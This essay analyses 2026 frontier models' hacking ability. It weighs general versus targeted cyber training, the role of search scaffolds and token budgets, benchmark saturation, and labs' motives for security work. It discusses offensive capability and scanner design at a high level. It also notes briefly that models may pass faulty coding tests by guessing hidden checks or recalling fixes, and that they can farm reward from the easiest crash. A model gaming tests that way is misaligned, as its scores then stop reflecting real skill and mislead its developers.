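The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is some of the strongest evidence that general progress improves hacking. Anthropic says it avoided training either model on cyber tasks, yet Opus 5 found crashes in twice as many targets and wrote full Firefox exploits six times as often. Its coding scores rose by only about ten points, but if a Firefox exploit took 20 independent steps, an increase in the success rate per step from 89% to 97% would be enough to explain the sixfold increase.

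Some of the gain could have other causes. Opus 5's training data run to May 2026. Mozilla had patched the Firefox flaws by then, and Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench that month, so the model may have read about some of the flaws in these tests. Its score also doubled on the OSS-Fuzz targets, where recall would help less because the model must find a new flaw in fully patched software. The training data also include text generated by other models, which Anthropic does not name. If some of it came from a Mythos model, Opus 5 could have learned security skills through distillation.

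Opus 5 has nearly caught up with Mythos 5 in coding and vulnerability discovery, but it remains well behind in exploitation. The premise that general training gives a model everything hacking requires therefore looks right for discovery but doubtful for exploit development, at least at Opus 5's level. The GPT-5.5 pair fits this pattern, since extra cyber training helped most with exploits.

Targeted training is a natural explanation for the remaining gap. In *Claude Opus 5*, his review of the system card, Mowshowitz says he thinks Opus 5 is weaker at attacks partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. But that explains the gap only if Mythos 5 had such training, and Anthropic's statements about Opus 5 do not establish this. Mythos 5 may also simply be larger. Anthropic charges half as much for Opus 5 as for Fable 5, which suggests a difference in size, though prices also depend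 on other things. Greater size could help with long chains of reasoning in ways that coding tests do not measure.

Refusals are a less likely explanation. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for most of these tests, and a model that was refusing would probably not have matched Mythos 5 at finding crashes. The model could still have refused at the final step of writing an exploit, and the system card does not report how often that happened.

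In AISI's tests, however, an earlier version of Opus 5 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considers comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On Doing Life, a similar network with basic defences such as antivirus software, Opus 5 once reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model had, though it completed fewer steps on average. AISI judges the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks once they have a foothold. These tests mostly require a model to find and link known weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. A model can apparently learn to do that without deliberate cyber training, even if it is worse at writing new exploits.

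Models trained without cyber tasks can still differ widely in cyber capability. Sonnet 5, another model that Anthropic says it did not optimise for security, solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench tasks, a tenth of Opus 5's rate, and wrote no full exploits on ExploitBench. If Anthropic's descriptions of their training are accurate, the difference must come largely from the models' general capability.

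### Beam, trained without exploit corpora

In October 2026, Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Reflection excluded exploit corpora, malware source code and practical attack instructions from the training data, and trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests. Beam is the only model discussed here whose developer explicitly says it removed the kind of data at issue.

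It is unclear how thorough the exclusion was. In describing its pretraining filters, Reflection mentions duplicates, sexual content and personal information, and says future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. Public write-ups of past flaws may therefore have stayed in the pretraining text, even if Reflection kept exploit collections out of the data it selected by hand.

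Reflection tested Beam and other open-weight models on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It ranked second on the 14 hard ones, though no model solved more than six, and it failed the single expert challenge. Overall, it beat the other Western open-weight models but not the leading open-weight models, the best two of which solved 31 of the 50.

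Beam ranked about the same in coding as in security. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, it scored 80.1%, well above two other Western models, Inkling (63.8%) and Nemotron 3 Ultra (56.4%). It was about level with one Chinese model, GLM-5.2 (81.0%), and behind another, Kimi K3 (88.3%). The similar rankings suggest that a model can reach a middling level of cyber skill without exploit corpora. If such corpora were essential at that level, Beam should have ranked lower in security than in coding.

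The comparison is loose, because the other developers used different data and methods, and Reflection did not train a second Beam with the excluded material. Refusals may also have lowered Beam's score, since it declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful cyber requests in a separate test, compared with 67.0% for Kimi K3. Most models solved nearly all of the easy challenges, so it is odd that Beam missed five of them and still came second on the hard ones. Refusals, chance, or a scaffold that Reflection had not tuned for security could explain this.

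Capture-the-flag challenges also barely test the ability for which exploit corpora should matter most, which is writing a full exploit for a browser or an operating system. Opus 5 fell furthest behind Mythos 5 on this ability, and none of Beam's published cyber results measure it. The exclusion may have greatly weakened Beam at advanced exploitation while barely affecting its results on ordinary challenges, or it may have made no difference to either.

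## How much comes from search systems and spending

Most comparisons between models hold the scaffold and the token budget fixed. Some sceptics think those two inputs explain more of the results than the model does. They argue that many models could have found the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous, and that the change in 2026 was companies building good search systems and paying to run them.

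The best-known version of this argument comes from AISLE, a start-up that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, says results depend on a model's intelligence per token, how many tokens a dollar buys, how fast the model generates them, and how much security expertise is built into the scaffold. Anthropic maximised intelligence per token, but Fort thinks the other three factors matter at least as much, because a cheap model can be run on every file while an expensive one can be run only on selected files.

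A small calculation shows the appeal. Suppose a strong model spots a certain flaw in half of its attempts, while a weak model spots it in 5% but costs a hundredth as much. For the price of one strong attempt, the weak model gets a hundred, and its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the flaw is beyond the weak model's ability, its success rate is zero and extra attempts are useless. Someone also has to pick out the correct report from the wrong ones.

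### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

In April 2026, Fort tested eight small or cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. For each flaw, the models received only the function that contained it and some added context, in a single request without tools. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

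The models' results differed sharply on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system related to FreeBSD. Only GPT-OSS-120b recovered all of the published analysis, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

Fort also tested the models on harmless code that looks dangerous. Some small models correctly classified it as safe, while many larger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not. He concludes that cyber capability is "jagged", meaning that it does not rise smoothly with model size. One attempt at each of a few tasks is weak evidence for ranking models, but the FreeBSD result shows that even a very small model can recognise a simple flaw when given the right function.

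After a reader pointed out that Fort's first test did not show that the models could tell flawed code from sound code, Fort gave six of them both the original FreeBSD function and the patched version, three times each. They reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the patched version. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Fort accepts that his prompt probably made the models more likely to report a flaw.

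Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) replied that most of the success in finding a flaw comes from isolating the function that contains it. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, and then only the relevant function, with eight runs each time. The table covers four of the models and counts the runs in which the main finding was the right flaw, even if the model explained it only in part.

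| Flaw and input | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, whole file | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| FreeBSD, function only | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| OpenBSD, whole file | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| OpenBSD, function only | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | At least 7 of 8 |

Narrowing the input made far more difference than switching between Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen. But many of the answers were incomplete when the models saw only the function. Opus 4.6 identified all three elements of the OpenBSD flaw in only one run. The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, once described that flaw correctly and then concluded that the code was safe.

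Semgrep's test is a fair objection to the claim that small models can do what Mythos Preview did, but it cannot show that only Mythos Preview could find these flaws, because Semgrep did not test that model. Eight runs are also very few compared with Anthropic's search, which Fort says cost tens of thousands of dollars. A model that finds a flaw in one run out of ten has a 43% chance of missing it in all eight.

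### Why false alarms dominate

Fort could reply that a scaffold can isolate functions too, by showing the model every function in turn. The difficulty is that nearly all of those functions are sound. If a share π of functions contain a flaw, the model detects a share d of the flawed ones and it wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones, then

share of reports that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

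If a program has 10,000 functions and ten are flawed, a model that catches all ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces about 510 reports, only 2% of them real. If a person needs an hour to check each report, finding each real flaw takes an average of 51 hours. At the two-thirds false-alarm rate in Fort's follow-up, the model would produce about 6,670 reports for the same ten flaws. That rate is probably too high for ordinary code, because it was measured on patched functions, which closely resemble vulnerable ones.

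For half of the reports to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Improving detection would hardly help, since the model in this example already catches every flaw. Human reviewers have to deal with the false reports, and Fort blames the large number of them for the end of the programme that paid people for finding flaws in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool.

A scaffold can filter reports by having a second model review them or by running the program to see whether it crashes. Requiring a working exploit is the most convincing filter, though Semgrep points out that this also discards real flaws if the model could not write an exploit for them. The filters therefore give a stronger model an advantage in discovery even if it is no better at spotting suspicious code. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview has an advantage in discovery mainly because it raises fewer false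 alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, so people spend less time on each real flaw.

### AISLE's scan of a whole codebase

Fort then built a deliberately simple scanner, described in *System Over Model*, that receives no hints about where to look. A cheap model summarises each file, searches it for flaws and reviews its own findings over several rounds. The scanner can search the rest of the codebase for text but cannot run code.

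He first tried the scanner on the file containing the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the patch. Three of the models had also been in the earlier test on the isolated function, so comparing the two sets of results gives a rough idea of what the scaffold adds. The table shows correct answers out of three.

| Model | Flawed code, single request | Flawed code, scanner | Patched code, single request | Patched code, scanner |
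|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The smallest model stopped raising the false alarm and still found the flaw twice, although it now had to read 1,653 lines of code instead of one function. The model that was already reliable did not improve. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs with the scanner, compared with two of eight runs on the same file with Semgrep's plain prompt.

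These numbers are small, and they somewhat overstate the scanner's performance. Fort knew about the flaw when he built the scanner, and he tuned its prompts for common memory errors. On the patched file, he counted only false reports of this particular flaw, so the model may also have falsely reported others.

Fort's more demanding trial covered the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. He used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings remained after the automatic review. With help from AI coding assistants, he checked the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and began committing a fix. Another was a memory error that appears to be about 26 years old, though its severity was still uncertain. The model runs cost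 under $100, including a scan of OpenBSD and all the comparisons between models.

Cheap models can therefore find new flaws in important software when a scaffold makes them search all of it. The $100 excludes Fort's time, and the coding assistants may have run on stronger models than the scanner did, in which case some of the skill came from those stronger models.

The scanner is also limited in what it can find. Fort reports possible bugs in OpenBSD but does not claim that the scanner found the 27-year-old flaw again. When he tried it on vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had previously found in OpenSSL, it reliably detected only a handful, and some of the others went undetected by every model. He chose one vulnerability for a closer comparison, and GPT-5.4 detected it in all three runs, while GPT-5.4-nano detected it in only one of three. So the model still matters for harder flaws,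 even with the same scaffold.

### Different searches find different flaws

Search systems also influence what kind of flaw a model finds. *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) describes how Okta, which makes login software, ran four search systems over hundreds of code repositories with the same two models, Mythos and one of OpenAI's cyber models. Systems that followed different sequences of steps tended to find different types of vulnerability. Running all four also created duplicate findings, potentially more false alarms, and more work for the people who checked the findings.

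If the order of steps matters this much, which of two models does better may depend on the scaffold. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, treats models as interchangeable parts of its scanning system, partly because a single model tends to examine code the same way each time.

A scaffold can also supply vulnerability data. OpenAI's *Patch the planet* describes a system by the security company Trail of Bits that takes in past CVE records, extracts patterns from them and searches other projects for related flaws. The system found many additional issues. The model benefits from public records without being trained on them, which makes the scaffold's contribution harder to distinguish from that of the data. If a developer excludes exploit corpora from training, as Reflection did with Beam, users can still give the model such material while it works.

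### The surge in reported flaws

The number of flaws reported in 2026 looks like strong evidence that models have improved. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April, when Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. These figures will probably grow because of delays in publishing records.

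Spending rose at the same time. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for those partners, offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added more. The number of flaws found is

flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

and only the second factor reflects how good the models and scaffolds are. If the organisations spent 3.6 times as much on searching in May as in an average month of 2025, the whole increase could have come from models no better than the old ones. If they spent ten times as much, each dollar found about a third as many flaws as before. That would not prove that the models had got worse either, because a search finds the easy flaws first and later ones cost more.

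The surge is therefore weak evidence about models. It would be strong evidence if the same organisations had run an older model over the same code with the same budget and found far fewer flaws. The partners' accounts do not provide this comparison. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it found no entirely new classes of flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

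Curl comes closer to a fair comparison, because its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners on the code before Mythos Preview examined it. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding issues than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI infers that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. That is plausible, but AISLE says that after the maintainers fixed the Mythos finding, its own system found six more vulnerabilities that received CVE records. If so, the search system mattered more than access to the newest model, at least on this codebase. But AISLE had been scanning curl since 2025 and so had more experience with it, and nobody has compared the two searches at equal cost. Curl is also one of the most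 heavily audited programs, so it is a poor guide to how much a new model would find in ordinary software.

The case for search systems and spending is strongest for finding vulnerabilities. It does not explain away the jump in exploit development, which is mostly what Epoch AI's cyber index measures.

### How far more computing goes

To measure what spending adds, evaluators can test one model with increasingly large budgets. AISI did this on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated network attack that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview kept completing more steps as its budget rose to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more. The result at that limit is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do on this network.

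The older models also improved with larger token budgets, but not equally. Even with 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 stayed well behind Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, stopped improving well before 10 million tokens. A budget of 100 million would probably not have improved its results further.

Extra computing power helps a model more if it can notice a failed step and try something else. Spending and model quality therefore multiply each other's effects, which weakens the argument that enough cheap attempts can replace a better model. The rise in spending may itself be a result of better models, since a company has little reason to pay for 100 million tokens if its model gets stuck after the first few million.

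When a model searches one file many times, each attempt can start afresh, unlike the steps of a long attack. Cheap models do best at this kind of repeated search, which is another reason to expect spending to account for more of the progress in finding vulnerabilities than in carrying out whole operations.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the Linux kernel

The largest published search so far combined a new model, extra cyber training, an elaborate scaffold and a large budget. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system that finds vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, checks them and writes patches. Axios, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), reported that the system identified 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 of them to gain administrator-level access. The model, GPT-6 Cyber, used about $1.2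 million in API credits, at the price a customer would pay.

That comes to about $700 per flaw identified and $1,270 per flaw exploited. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives a figure of roughly $1,280. These figures are averages over the whole run, and the next flaw would probably cost more once the system had found the easy ones. They also exclude the cost of training the model, building the system and paying the researchers who reviewed the findings before OpenAI reported them.

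OpenAI ran an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same scaffold. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws, so GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many. The scaffold cannot explain this difference. Like AISLE's scanner results, it shows that results still depend on the model even with a good search system.

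But at least two other things changed. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra, a newer general model than Sol, and OpenAI trained it specifically to find and validate exploitable flaws. The budgets may also have differed, since Bot Mutiny gives no cost for Sol's run. Sol may also have refused some of the work, as it declined almost all of OpenAI's requests for advanced security work in an earlier test.

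Two more runs would help separate the explanations. Running GPT-6 Astra in the same search system at the same cost would show what the extra cyber training added, and running GPT-6 Cyber with a plain scaffold would show how much the search system contributed. Counting the flaws GPT-6 Cyber had exploited after the first $100,000 of the original run would show the effect of the budget without a new run.

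Smaller tests give some evidence about the effect of the cyber training. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests. If Irregular is right, much of the lead over Sol probably comes from the newer general model. That would not settle the dispute between scale and data, because Astra may also have had cyber training, and the Linux search was the kind of long task on which GPT-6 Cyber did better.

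## Diminishing returns in coding and why laboratories turn to security

However much of their models' hacking ability comes from targeted training, laboratories evidently consider it worth the cost. OpenAI keeps releasing cyber versions of its models, and Anthropic has a team that builds security tasks for training. One explanation is that training on ordinary programming no longer pays as well as it did:

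1. The best models are near the ceiling on ordinary coding tests.
2. Further effort on coding therefore yields less than it used to.
3. Security is close to coding, easy to check automatically and far from its ceiling.
4. A laboratory therefore gains more by training its models on security.

Different public sources make different parts of this argument. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that progress on the leading coding test had slowed. *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) explains why security suits reinforcement learning. Brumley helped build ExploitBench and has a commercial interest, since he supplies some companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month. Millidge comes closest to the conclusion, as he sees security as the natural next target after software engineering, but he does not say that coding had stopped yielding gains. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic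 gives this as a reason when it announces its security work.

### Why OpenAI dropped two coding tests

Returns are diminishing on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding test. For each of its 500 problems from open-source projects, the model reads a description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

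OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models had often failed, and engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it had not asked for. There was also evidence of contamination, since GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

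The faulty problems make up about 16% of the test, so a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty ones would score about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required or remembered the original fixes. In either case, the last few points measure something other than programming skill.

SWE-bench Pro was not useful for long either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review checked by a researcher then found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

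Developers now report scores on newer tests that leave more room for improvement. In late 2026, the best models scored between about 50% and 75% on most of them.

### A full test can hide a growing ability

A test is saturated when scores on it can hardly rise any further. This does not mean that the ability behind the scores has stopped growing. Suppose one model's score rises from 20% to 50% and another's rises from 90% to 97%. The first gain looks more than four times larger, at 30 points against 7. In log-odds, the measure behind Epoch AI's index, the two gains are nearly equal:

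ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.20/0.80) ≈ 1.39

ln(0.97/0.03) − ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 1.28

If scores on the two tests rise equally steeply with ability, the two models have improved by about the same amount. The second model's gain looks smaller but can be worth more to a customer. For a programmer who needs ten changes in a row to work, the second model's improvement would raise the chance of success from 35% to 74%, while the first's would raise it from almost nothing to 0.1%.

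The two tests that OpenAI dropped show how much measured progress depends on the choice of test. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 0.35 in log-odds over six months, while scores on SWE-bench Pro rose by 2.60 over eight months. The tests involve similar work, and the two periods probably overlap. Broken tasks may have distorted the second figure, but the gap is so large that the test itself probably caused most of the slowdown on SWE-bench Verified.

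In security too, success rates can fail to reflect an improvement. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every run they finished on AISI's Zero Energy range, but *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and the median cost from $429 to $168.

### Signs that coding still pays

The second premise is about returns on effort, which are harder to observe than scores. A laboratory choosing between coding and security would compare

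rise in ability per unit of effort × value of that rise

for each. Laboratories do not publish how they divide their training effort, so outsiders cannot calculate the first factor. They can see only whether coding ability is still rising and whether customers still want more of it.

Coding ability is still rising, especially on hard tasks. The leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cognition's FrontierCode test sets demanding tasks and judges the results by the standards of production code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 29.3% on it, more than twice the 13.4% of Opus 4.8. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's newest models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

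Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the less powerful Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Returns may therefore be diminishing for simple work while remaining high for difficult work, where a model can replace the most human labour.

Anthropic also benefits from better coding in its own work. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. This is a crude measure, because models can write a lot of code that nobody needs. Still, a company that relies on its own models this much has a strong reason to keep improving them at programming. Coding also remains a selling point. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better coding and lower costs, among other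 improvements.

### Is security further from its ceiling?

The third premise was more plausible in 2025 than it is now. The table shows how scores changed between two recent pairs of models, using figures from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so the Anthropic rows use Fable's scores for coding and Mythos's for security.

| Test | Field | Older model | Newer model | Gain in log-odds |
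|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, 5.1 to 5.2** | | | | |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 32.4% | 49.1% | 0.70 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Coding | 56.3% | 69.9% | 0.59 |
| CyScenarioBench | Cyber | 61.7% | 76.3% | 0.69 |
| CVE Rediscovery | Cyber | 78.3% | 89.6% | 0.87 |
| **OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra** | | | | |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Coding | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.07 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Coding | 47.5% | 53.3% | 0.23 |
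| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 37.3% | 57.9% | 0.84 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Cyber | 79.1% | 85.4% | 0.44 |
| ExploitGym | Cyber | 30.3% | 42.4% | 0.53 |
| SRE-Bench | Cyber | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.76 |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | Cyber | 5.5% | 39.0% | 2.40 |

Anthropic's models have more room to improve on its coding tests than on its cyber tests, which is the opposite of what the argument assumes, and they improved about equally on both. OpenAI's figures fit the argument better, because the largest gains are in security. But the tests differ in how steeply scores rise with ability, so only large differences in the last column are informative. A larger gain in security also doesn't show that the same effort yields more there, since OpenAI may have put more effort into security.

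The two ExploitBench results show how much the apparent ceiling depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version. OpenAI built the second version from flaws of the previous three months, because models might have learned about the older ones in training. Astra succeeded on only 39% of it, though the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. Security tests seem to be following the same cycle as coding tests, in which models approach the maximum score on one test and a harder one replaces it.

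Zero Energy went through this cycle unusually fast. AISI spent five months designing and building it, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Much of the remaining room for improvement in security may be in software that the tests leave out. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, expected Mythos Preview to be weakest on unfamiliar software such as industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking systems. This was a prediction rather than a measurement, and newer models may do better. Training models on such software would also be expensive, because much of it is not freely available to practise on.

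The claim that security tasks are easy to check has better support. Programming tasks also come with automatic checks, but OpenAI's two audits found that these often reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. If developers build training tasks from old code changes in the same way, they will sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. Crashes and captured secrets are much less ambiguous evidence of success. This would be a reason to train on security even if training on coding still brought the same gains.

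Security checks are hard to design, though. Brumley points out that a program can contain flaws its testers don't know about. He reports that half of the carefully prepared programs in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had unintended vulnerabilities. A model can keep collecting rewards for the easiest flaw if a check rewards any crash, but a check that rewards only the flaw the testers had in mind gives no credit for other real flaws the model finds. Experts have to design the checks and read the model's attempts, so good security tasks remain scarce.

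The closeness of security to coding supports the case for separate cyber training less than it seems to. OpenAI marketed GPT-5.2-Codex for both "professional software engineering and defensive cybersecurity" and said that general improvements carry over to security. If they do, a laboratory that keeps working on coding gets much of the security benefit anyway. Separate cyber training is then useful only for skills that general training doesn't develop, most likely exploit development. Even for exploit development the benefit varies, since GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than its general version on one exploit test and lower on another.

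### Defenders, customers and governments

Laboratories most often explain their turn to security as a way to help defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that the company is investing in making its models better at defensive tasks because defenders are often outnumbered and short of resources. This stated motive is well documented, and both companies have built large programmes around it.

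Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. The partners use Anthropic's Mythos models to find flaws in their own software and in other important programs. By late May, they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company says progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch them. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June.

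OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak, which combines its cyber models with access for approved defenders, a security product called Codex Security and help for open-source projects. OpenAI reported in June that Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks had counted more than 500,000 others as fixed. More than 30 open-source projects had agreed to join Patch the Planet, the branch of Daybreak in which security researchers check findings and patches before maintainers receive them.

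These programmes show that the companies act on their stated motive, but not that it was the main reason for the training, because the programmes also bring in customers. Codex Security is a product, and Daybreak has a partner scheme that lets security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks build OpenAI's models into their own products. Anthropic has a rival product, now called Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2.

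When Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, CrowdStrike's shares fell by as much as 7.9% and Okta's by 9.6%, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The falls suggest that investors took the business seriously, but they are little evidence of Anthropic's motives. The sales motive is partly documented, since both laboratories openly sell security products, but how much it influenced training is an inference. Anthropic does not charge extra for the model with stronger cyber access, since Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. It could still earn a good deal from security, because searching large codebases uses so many tokens.

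Advanced hacking skills also cost laboratories sales. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, and The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its cyber capability. A company that cared only about revenue from its general models might prefer to leave out some of these skills.

Governments are another source of demand. In June, OpenAI said that within a month it had set up access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and institutions of the European Union. It was also working with US agencies on testing and on protecting government networks. Anthropic consulted the US government before it expanded Glasswing. The companies had already built the models by then, so it is only an inference that government demand led them to train on security. Government interest can also be a burden. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time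 in 2026, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations only after the government approved it.

### Scores, safety tests and publicity

Laboratories compete openly on cyber tests. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber with a record score on CyberGym and GPT-6 Astra with a perfect score on ExploitBench. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 lists the model's 76.3% on CyScenarioBench beside 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, though according to a footnote the two scores come from different tasks.

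The competition is documented, but that laboratories train models to win it is an inference. Brumley's advice gives this inference some support. He recommends using a benchmark to find where a model fails and then building training tasks for the missing skills. Following this advice will raise benchmark scores whether or not that is the aim. Millidge worried in April that cyberattacks would become a general benchmark on which laboratories compete, and the laboratories' announcements since then suggest that he was right.

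Safety tests may have made such training easier, because laboratories could reuse them as training tasks. Millidge suspects that Anthropic did, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that it did.

Coding offers a precedent for a safety measure becoming a competitive target. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the test as part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking dangerous capabilities. A model's ability to do software engineering on its own was meant to help show whether it had reached a medium level of risk. Within about a year, developers were advertising new models with their SWE-bench Verified scores. This change in the test's use does not show that anyone trained on the test itself.

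Critics also suspect that publicity plays a part. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the programme "a fantastic PR move". He complains that journalists repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company would not release details. Schneier and Lie had been milder in April. They compared the announcement to a highlight reel, because Anthropic had not said how often the model raised false alarms, but they thought the company was trying to act responsibly.

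Glasswing brought Anthropic attention, but it is an inference that Anthropic wanted that attention, and a further inference that wanting it influenced training. A desire for publicity better explains how a company announces a capability than why it developed it. If Mythos Preview's skills were a by-product of general training, as Anthropic says, the company may have decided to publicise them only after discovering them.

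### Whether laboratories needed coding to slow down

The timing suggests that laboratories did not turn to security because they had run out of gains in coding. Anthropic already had researchers working on Sonnet 4.5's security skills in 2025, when SWE-bench Pro scores still had plenty of room to improve. If the benchmark's eight-month rise ended with Fable 5, which scored 80.3% in June 2026, the best score in about October 2025 was only 23.3%. The companies were also testing their models on their own work, where they could see how much was left to improve, so they were not relying only on SWE-bench Verified, where the best models' scores of about 75% might have suggested that coding was nearly finished.

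OpenAI's history also fits the argument poorly. Its models' score on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with direct cyber training. By that measure, OpenAI's models were already much of the way to the ceiling in security when direct training began, though they still had a lot of room to improve at harder skills, such as writing browser exploits.

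Anthropic's choices since then are the strongest evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which laboratories train on whatever offers the largest gain. Anthropic says it deliberately left cyber tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, while both models' coding skills continued to matter to customers. It apparently weighed the risk of giving the public a model skilled at hacking as well as the return on training.

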